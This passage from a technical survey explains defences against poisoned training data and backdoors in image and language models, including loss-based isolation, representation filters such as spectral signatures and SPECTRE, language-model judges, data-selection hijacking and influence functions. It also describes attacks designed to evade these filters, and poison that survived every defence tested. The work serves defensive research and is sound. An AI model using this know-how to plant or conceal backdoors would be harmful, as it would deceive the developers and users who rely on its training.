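Dropping reviews with losses above 1 removes the flipped labels but not the backdoor, which requires a second rule that drops reviews with losses below 0.1. Together the two rules would remove all the bad data, but also 180 of the 900 sound reviews, including every unusual one. Real losses overlap more than these invented ones.

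### Anti-backdoor learning

Li and colleagues found that simply dropping low-loss images early in training doesn't work. Some backdoored images still have a high loss at that point, and several powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a few missed ones are enough. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method therefore widens the gap between the two groups, then makes the model unlearn the backdoor:

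1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the method tries to hold each image's loss near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the label. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the method reverses the gradient and pushes the loss back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while many backdoored images fall through it because their loss drops so fast.
2. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.
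3. For the other 80 epochs, it trains normally on the remaining 99% and reverses the gradient on the isolated 1%. The model gets worse at giving the attacker's label to images with the trigger.

In the last stage, the quantity that training minimises is

average loss on the 99% − average loss on the isolated 1%

If the adversary poisoned 10% of the images, the model still learns normally from at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. The reversal can outweigh them because the formula averages the isolated images and the rest separately, which gives each isolated image 99 times the weight of any other image. The poisoned images also share a target label, so breaking the link between trigger and label on some of them weakens it for the rest.

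Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. When the data contained no poison, it lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. It worked less well against triggers that cover the whole image or change from one image to the next. An attack that blends a second picture into the background still succeeded 16% of the time, and one that uses a different trigger for each image succeeded 18%. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers resemble patterns in clean images.

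### Progressive isolation

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, use early loss only to get started. They train with the same 'hold near a threshold' loss, then take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a provisional poisoned set and the 20% with the highest loss as a provisional clean set. Next, they look for channels (internal feature detectors in the network) that respond unusually strongly to the provisional poisoned set. The score for each channel is

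highest response in the poisoned set − (mean + 3 standard deviations in the clean set)

The method picks the channels with the highest scores in each layer, adds up each image's responses in those channels, and splits the dataset into two groups by that total. It adds the lower group to the clean set, which gives a better estimate of normal responses, and repeats the process for eight rounds. In the final training stage, it reverses the gradient on a suspect image only while the model still predicts the attacker's label, to avoid damaging the model by unlearning too much.

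Most of the seven attacks poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. In six of the seven, the method found 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0% of the clean ones. In the other, which uses reflections as triggers, it found 99.65% and wrongly flagged 0.42%. On average, anti-backdoor learning found 90.6% and wrongly flagged 1.1%.

Learning speed probably contributes little to these results. When Chen, Wu and Zhou deliberately filled 80% of the provisional poisoned set with clean images, the method still found at least 99.7% of the poison in each of five attacks. It relies mainly on the model's internal responses, as do filters that cluster a model's representations. The method also assumes that the developer knows the dataset contains poison. Its clustering step splits any dataset in two, and Chen, Wu and Zhou don't report what it removes from a clean one. They leave wrong labels to future work.

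### How the image defences held up

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small and easy. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using each defence's default settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, anti-backdoor learning did increasing damage as the share of poison rose:

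| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% |
| 1% | 64.0% |
| 5% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 17.9% |

On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images, the defence's clean accuracy collapsed. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have helped this and other defences. But a developer who doesn't know what the attack looks like has no obvious way to tune them, so the results with default settings are informative.

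An attacker might also design a trigger that the model learns at a normal speed. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tested this against their own defence, which separates images by how much their loss falls. They optimised the trigger so that the loss fell by similar amounts on poisoned and clean images. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defence but only 1.4% of the time with it. This is encouraging, although the same people designed both the defence and the attack. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of published defences considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

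### Pretrained models often learn the task first

Pretraining can reverse the order in which a model learns the backdoor and the real task. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on poisoned text. Accuracy on the real task rose before the attack success rate did. They found the same order in an image model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned at a low learning rate, when the trigger was a small patch. They suggest that a pretrained model already has features suited to the real task, so it can learn it quickly, whereas the networks in Li and colleagues' experiments were trained from scratch.

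In the table of reviews above, a pretrained model would probably give the backdoored examples a high loss at first, because their labels contradict the text. Keeping only low-loss examples would then help against the backdoor, but isolating low-loss examples as suspected poison would pick out mostly sound reviews. Before using loss to select examples, a developer therefore has to know whether the model learns the poisoned or the sound ones first.

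Zhu, Qin and colleagues used this later learning as a defence by training less, with fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or fewer adjustable weights. In one test with film reviews and rare words as triggers, they shrank the bottleneck through which training adjusts the model. This cut the attack success rate from 97% to 8% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The result fits an earlier finding in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) that a model can't learn a backdoor if training constrains its complexity enough.

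The same restriction hurts legitimate minority data. Zhu, Qin and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news stories, none of them poisoned, and trained the model to judge the reviews and sort the news by topic. The tightest restriction lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news. Slow learning here is a sign that examples are rare and different from the rest, whether or not anyone planted them.

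Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, found a different speed signal in language models. The embeddings of trigger tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, changed more during training than those of ordinary tokens. For rare-word triggers, the gap was about 0.1 when they trained only the embeddings, but about 0.01 when they trained the whole model, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. This is consistent with the finding that models learn the task first, because a token's embedding can change a lot before the model reliably responds to the trigger.

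Jiang and colleagues' defence trains the embeddings separately, flags the tokens that move most, and overwrites the parts of their embeddings that changed. It then fine-tunes the model on a little clean data, so the developer needs some trusted examples. With 10% of the data poisoned, the defence held the success rate of attacks on a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights to 5% when they used an inserted sentence and 22% when they used an unusual sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it works on more advanced language models.

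### Letting a small model absorb the backdoor

Another family of methods gives the backdoor somewhere else to go. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, train a shallow model alongside the main one and combine their predictions:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + β × log b)

Here p is the main model's set of probabilities, b is the shallow model's, β sets the shallow model's influence, and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the main model is undecided between two labels. If the shallow model has already learned the trigger and gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, the combined probability is also 0.99. The error that reaches the main model is 0.01, instead of the 0.5 it would be if the shallow model were undecided too, so the main model learns little from that example. After training, the developer throws the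 shallow model away.

With an extra step to handle wrong labels, the method reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews from 98% to 6% for attacks using rare words and from 96% to 23% for those using sentence structures. A model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label to 25% of the inputs with that sentence structure, so little of the attack's effect remained. The results depended heavily on the setting. On offensive-language data, Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 8% for rare words and 6% for inserted sentences. When Jiang and colleagues retested the method on a dataset for the same task, they found rates of 99% and 96%.

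Zhu, Wang and colleagues adapt the idea to image networks trained from scratch in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026). They found that poisoned and clean images were more entangled in these networks than in a pretrained one. They add a short branch that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. Early in training, this branch learns the backdoor more strongly than the main network does, and extra loss terms then push the two apart. They warn that a complex trigger can be too hard for the branch to learn early, so the main network may learn it instead.

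### Subtle triggers, correct labels and a single pass

In language models too, complex triggers reduce the difference in learning speed between poisoned and clean examples. When Zhu, Qin and colleagues cut training from ten epochs to one, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 35% when the trigger was an inserted sentence, but only from 86% to 62% when it was a biblical writing style. A style changes the whole text, so the model has many cues to learn from.

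The difference in learning speed can still be detectable when poisoned examples have correct labels. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rates of two such attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.09% and 0%, though the loss fell more slowly in one of them than in most other attacks. Narcissus, a newer attack of this kind, was much harder to stop in Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100. Several defences stopped it only by reducing accuracy on clean data to below 10%.

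Contrastive learning trains a model without labels by teaching it to give similar representations to related inputs. For this setting, *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned examples early in training, using abnormal representations instead of the loss. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for language-model fine-tuning, analyses the structure of each example's gradient. Both methods rely on poisoned examples affecting training differently from clean ones, but neither needs the model to learn them faster or slower.

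A single pass through the training data is enough to install a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models for one epoch by default. Anti-backdoor learning can't run as designed in that setting, because it takes 20 epochs to find suspicious examples. The loss on each example is also harder to interpret, because it depends on what the model has already seen. The hundredth example with a trigger may have a much lower loss than the first because the model has already learned from the 99 before it.

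Order affects the final result too. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. If they all came at the start, enough clean training afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. If they came at the end, the attacker needed more of them the longer the clean training had lasted. The surrounding data also matters, since in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the clean examples that made a backdoor learnable had the same task and format as the poisoned ones.

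A developer could train a disposable model for several epochs just to record how the losses change. Doing this is affordable for a small fine-tuning set, but it would multiply the cost of pretraining.

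## Filtering experiments on text, labels and internal representations

Besides measuring how fast a model learns each example, a developer can use other filters to look for poisoned examples. Some check the words in each example or whether its label is right. Others train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each example before producing an answer. Each of these filters relies on an assumption that an adversary may be able to violate.

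### Activation clustering

An adversary might add a trigger to pictures of a handwritten 7 and label them "8". A model trained on them answers "8" both for these pictures and for real 8s, but it has learned to recognise real 8s by their shape and the altered pictures as a 7 with a trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) expected this difference to appear in the model's last hidden layer, just before the answer. Their method takes all the training examples that the model puts in one class, compresses each example's representation in that layer to ten numbers, and uses the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two groups.

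K-means returns two groups even if the class is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick way is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, one group usually held about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes split more evenly, at most 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable way is to train a new model without one of the groups, have it classify that group, and calculate

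examples given their own label / examples given the most common other label

If the new model classifies 90 of the suspect "8"s as 7s and only one as an 8, the score is about 0.01. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5.

When 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned, clustering the model's internal representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method was also 100% accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews with a planted signature. Developers could then correct the labels instead of deleting the examples. When a third of the MNIST data was poisoned, 14 more epochs of training with corrected labels cut the error rate from over 31% to under 2% for every digit.

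These early results came from small datasets with conspicuous triggers and many poisoned examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for extreme points instead of groups. Their method has four steps:

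1. Train a model on the suspect data and collect the representations of all examples with the same label.
2. Centre them by subtracting their mean.
3. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the mean in that direction, remove the highest scorers, and retrain.

The score of example i is

scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is its representation, r̄ is the mean representation for the label, and v is the direction of greatest variance, written as a list of numbers with length 1. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results.

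Here is the calculation for five images labelled "bird", with only two numbers in each representation:

| Image | Representation | Centred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 7) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (3, 5) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (4, 6) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (2, 6) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (8, 6) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The mean is (4, 6). The squares of the centred values add up to 22 for the first number and 2 for the second, so the direction of greatest variance is (1, 0), and each image's score is the square of its first centred number. The method removes 1.5 times as many examples as the developer thinks could be poisoned. If the developer allows for one poisoned image and rounds 1.5 up to 2, the method removes the poisoned image and the clean image with a score of 4.

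Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two kinds of example if their means are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² the largest variance that either kind has in any direction. It is enough that

(distance between the means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The guarantee requires a distance of about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is poisoned, so its condition is harder to meet when the adversary uses less poison.

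To test the method, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark such as a coloured pixel, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean images. In their main tests, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time without a defence. After filtering and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data, even though as many as 57 poisoned images remained. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean images more varied. It did not work on raw pixels.

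Researchers still use the spectral signature method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### SPECTRE

The spectral score fails if the clean examples vary more in some other direction. In the table above, suppose the first two clean images were (3, 12) and (3, 0). The mean would still be (4, 6), but the direction of greatest variance would be (0, 1). Those two clean images would score 36 each and the poisoned image would score 0, so the filter would remove both clean images and keep the poisoned one.

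*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which spectral filtering removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. With 125 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class and a single pixel as the trigger, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 83% after filtering.

Their method, SPECTRE, first estimates the mean and spread of the clean data using robust statistics, which a minority of bad points can't shift far. It then rescales the representations so that the clean data is equally spread in every direction. In the altered example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 0.71 in the first number and 4.24 in the second. Dividing by these puts every clean image 1.4 from the clean mean and the poisoned image 7.1 from it. SPECTRE's final score combines an example's overall distance from the centre with its distance in the direction of greatest variance,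 because neither distance alone worked against every attack.

In the test with 125 images, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to zero. It kept the rate at or below 0.4% in all 15 tests with pixels or wave patterns as triggers. It also worked on poisoned images with correct labels. In one such test, it removed all 125 poisoned images, while activation clustering removed 17 and the spectral filter removed one.

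However, SPECTRE needs more assumptions than the earlier filters. The guarantee for its estimates requires the representations of clean examples to follow a bell-shaped distribution. It also requires far more examples than a CIFAR-10 class contains, so the method has to compress the representations first. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

### When the representations don't separate

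Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a trained model's representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that they need not. They compared six earlier attacks with two of their own, designed to avoid the separation, using 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in each case:

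| Filter | Poison removed, earlier attacks | Poison removed, new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% |

After SPECTRE had filtered the data, the two new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could find some separation between them and the clean images, but a developer doesn't know which ones are poisoned. The attacks also became easier to detect when they used 1,000 images, though an adversary can choose to use fewer.

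A developer may not notice that a filter has failed. The spectral filter, for example, removes a fixed number of examples from every class, whether or not they are poisoned. When Qi and colleagues ran it on a dataset with no poison, it discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

One response is to make the difference larger on purpose. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes confusion training, which gives examples from a trusted set random labels and mixes them into training with a high weight. This stops the model from learning the normal connection between, say, feathers and "bird". But the trusted examples contain no trigger, so the model can still learn the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label. If the model still predicts a suspect example's given label, that example is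 probably poisoned.

For CIFAR-10, 250 to 2,000 trusted images were enough. Qi and colleagues report better results than 14 other defences across 14 attacks and four datasets. The method relies on the attack using a trigger that is missing from the trusted set, so it offers little protection against false claims or a general change of character, which need no trigger.

### Checking labels and text

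Many early backdoor attacks are easy to spot by eye because the labels are wrong, such as a truck labelled "deer". Checking labels can catch these attacks with little effort, but not attacks that use correct labels. Labels are also harder to check for language models, because many fine-tuning examples answer open-ended questions with no single correct answer.

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. If the two datasets are the same size and "zephyr" appears 200 times in the suspect data but twice in the reference data, the ratio is 100, and the filter removes the examples containing the word. This method assumes that the poison uses unusual words. It can miss a trigger made of common words, and it may remove harmless specialist text whose vocabulary is missing from the reference data.

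A developer can also have a language model judge which training examples to remove. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a judge that first reads 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removes every example that matches one. A judge can work only if the harm is visible in the text of an example or in a pattern across many examples.

The word filter and the judge both caught every example of a crude backdoor whose trigger was an odd word. The word filter flagged none of the clean examples in that dataset, and the judge flagged 6%. On a dataset without the poison, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%. A subtler attack used examples about Israeli dishes. The word filter missed all of them, even with a clean version of the same data for comparison, while a judge with a full description of the attack caught them all.

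But Draganov and colleagues found one form of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including SPECTRE and having another model paraphrase every response.

### Selecting for quality

Developers who have more fine-tuning data than they need often use an automatic selector, which scores each record for quality or usefulness and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* that these selectors can favour harmful records, which then make up a larger share of the selected data than of the original pool. A selector that screened out one kind of harm sometimes favoured another, so developers can't solve the problem just by choosing a safer selector.

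Ren and colleagues propose a defence, CONCERT, that starts by auditing the suppliers. Suppose a selector keeps 15% of a large pool and one supplier contributed 100 records. If that supplier's records were average, the selector would keep about 15. If it keeps 60, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the audit flags the supplier for review. The supplier may simply be very good, so the flag does not prove malice.

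CONCERT then ranks every record with a second selector, chosen because its rankings agree least with the original selector's. It assigns each record the worse of its two ranks and keeps the best-ranked records, up to the same total as before. For example, a record in the top 2% on one ranking but only the top 70% on the other counts as top 70%, so CONCERT probably drops it.

Ren and colleagues tested this on pools in which 9% to 10% of the records were harmful. With the original selector, records containing insecure code were 6.67 times as common in the selected data as in the pool, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in 56 of 90 tests. With CONCERT, both figures fell to zero. For false facts, the ratio fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the loss of truthfulness shrank by 75%, so some harmful records were still selected. CONCERT kept 96% of the original selector's high-value clean records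 in the false-facts test and 90% in the code test. The second selector alone would have kept only 51% and 60%, respectively.

The audit needs reliable information about who supplied what, and it becomes much weaker if an adversary splits the data among several suppliers. When there were six, a cautious version of the audit detected them 29% of the time for false facts and 17% of the time for code. The second ranking doesn't require knowing the supplier, but it fails if both selectors pick the same harmful records. Ren and colleagues tested an adversary who knew the selection rule and used it to choose among ready-made records. The defence still mostly worked, but they did not test an adversary who writes new records designed to be picked by both selectors.

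### Precision, recall and base rates

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. A filter with good recall can still have very low precision if the base rate, the share of all examples that are poisoned, is low.

Suppose that one example in a thousand is poisoned, in a dataset of a million. A filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of clean examples:

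| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 / 50,850, or 1.8%. Even perfect recall would raise it only to 2%. If 10% of the data were poisoned, as in some of the early experiments, the same filter would have a precision of 67%. Results from heavily poisoned datasets can therefore make a filter look far more useful than it would be on lightly poisoned data. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate on this dataset.

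Reviewing the flagged examples by hand at one a minute would take about 850 hours. Deleting them all is quicker but also removes 5% of the clean data. That may not matter much if the losses are random, but filters tend to flag unusual examples, which may be the only ones that contain a rare fact. The 100 poisoned examples that remain may also be enough for an attack, as Li and colleagues found for some image backdoors.

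Applying a second, equally good filter to the flagged examples would raise precision. If the two filters made independent mistakes, both would flag the same 810 poisoned examples and about 2,500 clean ones, for a precision of 24%. But the number of poisoned examples missed would rise from 100 to 190. To reach a precision of 50% with a single filter that still caught 900 poisoned examples, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, far below the 3.6% and 7.8% that Draganov and colleagues measured on clean data.

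### When filtering is worth it

Filtering is often worth doing despite these limits. Counting words takes very little compute and can stop a crude attack before the developer pays for a training run. Qi and colleagues point out that developers can use a cleaned dataset to train any model, and that a small model can clean the data for a larger one. A filter that finds only some of the poisoned data can still supply examples for other defences, such as anti-backdoor learning.

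Filters that use internal representations take more compute, because the developer has to train a model on the suspect data first. A judge has to read every example, which is affordable for tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples but expensive for a pretraining corpus. Most research has focused on defences applied after training begins. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defences worked on finished models, and fewer than 5% worked before training, alone or in combination with a later stage.

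Some poison can survive every filter that Draganov and colleagues tested, so they recommend also auditing the model after training. An auditor can do this without the training data. For example, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning.

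## How influence functions trace a behaviour to training examples

The filters described so far judge an example by its words, its label or its internal representation. A developer who has seen a model misbehave can ask more directly whether it would still do so if a particular example had been left out of its training data. Removing the example and retraining would reliably answer this, but checking a million examples that way would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the answer from one trained model.

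### The formula

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Suppose that training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss over n examples. The developer then gives one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × L(z, θ)

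where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, because the average already counts z with a weight of 1/n.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. At the lowest point all slopes are zero, so the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of L(z, θ) equals zero.
2. If ε changes slightly, the weights have to move so that this sum stays at zero. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that gives the change in the average loss's gradient as the weights move. The weights therefore move by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε, where ∇ means "gradient of" and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
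3. Let φ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability that the model gives to a harmful answer. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the gradient of φ gives the change in the behaviour:

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The example's negative gradient is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The behaviour gradient, ∇φ, is the direction that strengthens the behaviour. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. If many of them depend on a weight, the average loss curves steeply in that direction, and one example can move the weight only a little. Removing z changes φ by about −1/n times z's influence.

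### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts review scores out of ten. It has one weight for ordinary reviews and one for reviews that contain "zephyr", and each weight is the predicted score for that kind of review. The loss is half the squared error. Seven of the eight ordinary reviews have a score of 3 and one has a score of 7, so the best prediction for them is 3.5. The two "zephyr" reviews have scores of 2 and 9, so the best prediction for them is 5.5. An adversary wrote the reviews with scores of 7 and 9.

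The gradient for each review is the prediction minus the score, which is −3.5 for both of the adversary's reviews. The Hessian entry for each weight is the share of reviews that use it, which is 0.8 for the ordinary weight and 0.2 for the "zephyr" weight. The inverses of these entries are 1.25 and 5.

| Review removed | Gradient | Inverse Hessian | Estimated change in prediction | Actual change |
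|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, score 7 | −3.5 | 1.25 | −0.44 | −0.5 |
| "Zephyr", score 9 | −3.5 | 5 | −1.75 | −3.5 |

The estimate correctly ranks the "zephyr" review as more important for its own kind of prediction. Without the inverse Hessian, both estimates would be −0.35. The estimate for the "zephyr" review is half the true change because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, but removing one of two reviews is a large change. With 100 "zephyr" reviews, the error would be about 1%.

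Koh and Liang removed handwritten digits from MNIST, retrained a simple classifier, and found that the actual changes closely matched their estimates. In another test, they trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the estimate, every training 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise another 7, although many were harmful.

The formula scores examples one at a time, so it can miss effects that exist only in combination.

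### Replacing the Hessian

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10^18 entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided storing the Hessian by approximating ∇φᵀH⁻¹ in many small steps. A developer needs to do this only once for each behaviour and can then compare the result with every example's gradient. But accurate results often require thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

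Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a faster approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. It works as follows:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller table per layer.
2. It approximates each layer's table with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries. The two small tables have 17 million between them.
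3. It finds the main directions of the small tables and measures the curvature along each direction from data.
4. It adds a small number, called damping, to each curvature and divides by the result. Damping stops nearly flat directions from producing enormous scores.

In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the slower step-by-step method.

The developer still has to compute a gradient for every training example. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-weight model takes 145 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Lower numerical precision, batching and a smaller stand-in model cut this to 7.5 hours.

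A developer who wants to trace many behaviours without recomputing the gradients also has to store them. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. Dot products between gradients stay roughly the same, so gradients that pointed in similar directions still do. Longer lists give better scores but take more space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the space by storing each projected gradient as the product of two short lists. In one test, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while an earlier method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. LoRIF also ran on a model with 70 billion weights and a set of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

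### Comparing gradients directly

Some methods drop the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive their method, TracIn, from a single training step. A step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on a test example z′ then falls by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). TracIn adds up these amounts over training, in practice at a few saved checkpoints:

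TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints of η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

TracIn measures how much an example contributed to a behaviour during training, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out. If an adversary plants 100 near-identical examples, removing one changes little because the other 99 remain, but TracIn can still give all 100 a high score.

A dot product also favours examples with large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that this overestimates the influence of some outliers. Cosine similarity corrects for gradient size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. Suppose the behaviour gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 with it and a cosine of 1, while one with gradient (3, 10) has a dot product of 3 but a cosine of only 0.29.

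*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity at the final checkpoint, with a 256-dimensional random projection. In the paper's retraining tests, this method did almost as well as EK-FAC.

### SimpleLoRIF

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, adapted LoRIF to search a large fine-tuning dataset for examples that push a model towards unsafe answers. Their version, SimpleLoRIF, takes several shortcuts:

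- It drops the Hessian and compares gradients directly.
- It computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the groups of layers closest to the output.
- It projects each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 table and stores that as two lists of 32 numbers, so each layer takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

If a layer's two lists are u and v, the similarity between a training example and a target answer is

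sum over layers of (u_train · u_target) × (v_train · v_target)

Reddy and colleagues used a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. This took 61 minutes on eight H100s, or about 32 examples a second per GPU. The targets were 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset.

Reddy and colleagues drop the Hessian because, they say, they need only a ranking. But the Hessian can change a ranking too, as the two "adversary" reviews above show, so this shortcut needs testing. The researchers chose the number of blocks on a separate maths task, by checking how well gradient similarity predicted which questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Two blocks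 gave 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The signal is modest, though the task is also quite different from finding unsafe data.

### Concept Influence

A single harmful answer is a poor stand-in for a general trait such as "evil", because it also has a topic, a style and particular words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures influence on a direction inside the model. Training a simple classifier to recognise the trait from the model's internal representations can provide this direction. If v is the direction and a(x) is the representation of a test input x at one layer, the measured behaviour is φ = v · a(x), and the rest of the formula stays the same.

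Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula until it needs no gradients:

1. They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients.
2. Both gradients pass through the layer's representation. The chain rule therefore turns the score into −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to that representation and M describes how the weights connect the test input with the training example. They replace M with the identity too, which leaves −v · g.
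3. The direction −g is the one in which the representation would have to move to fit the training answer better. They approximate it by the difference between the representation of the training answer and that of the model's own answer.

The result is the projection difference that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used in their work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits:

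score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The third step is an informal argument. An even simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v · a(training answer).

The vector filter and the projection difference can rank examples differently. Suppose one training answer scores 5.0 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 4.6, while another training answer scores 2.8 and the model's own scores 0.4. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (2.4 against 0.4), because training on it would change the model more.

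Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed compared with influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1× |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4× |

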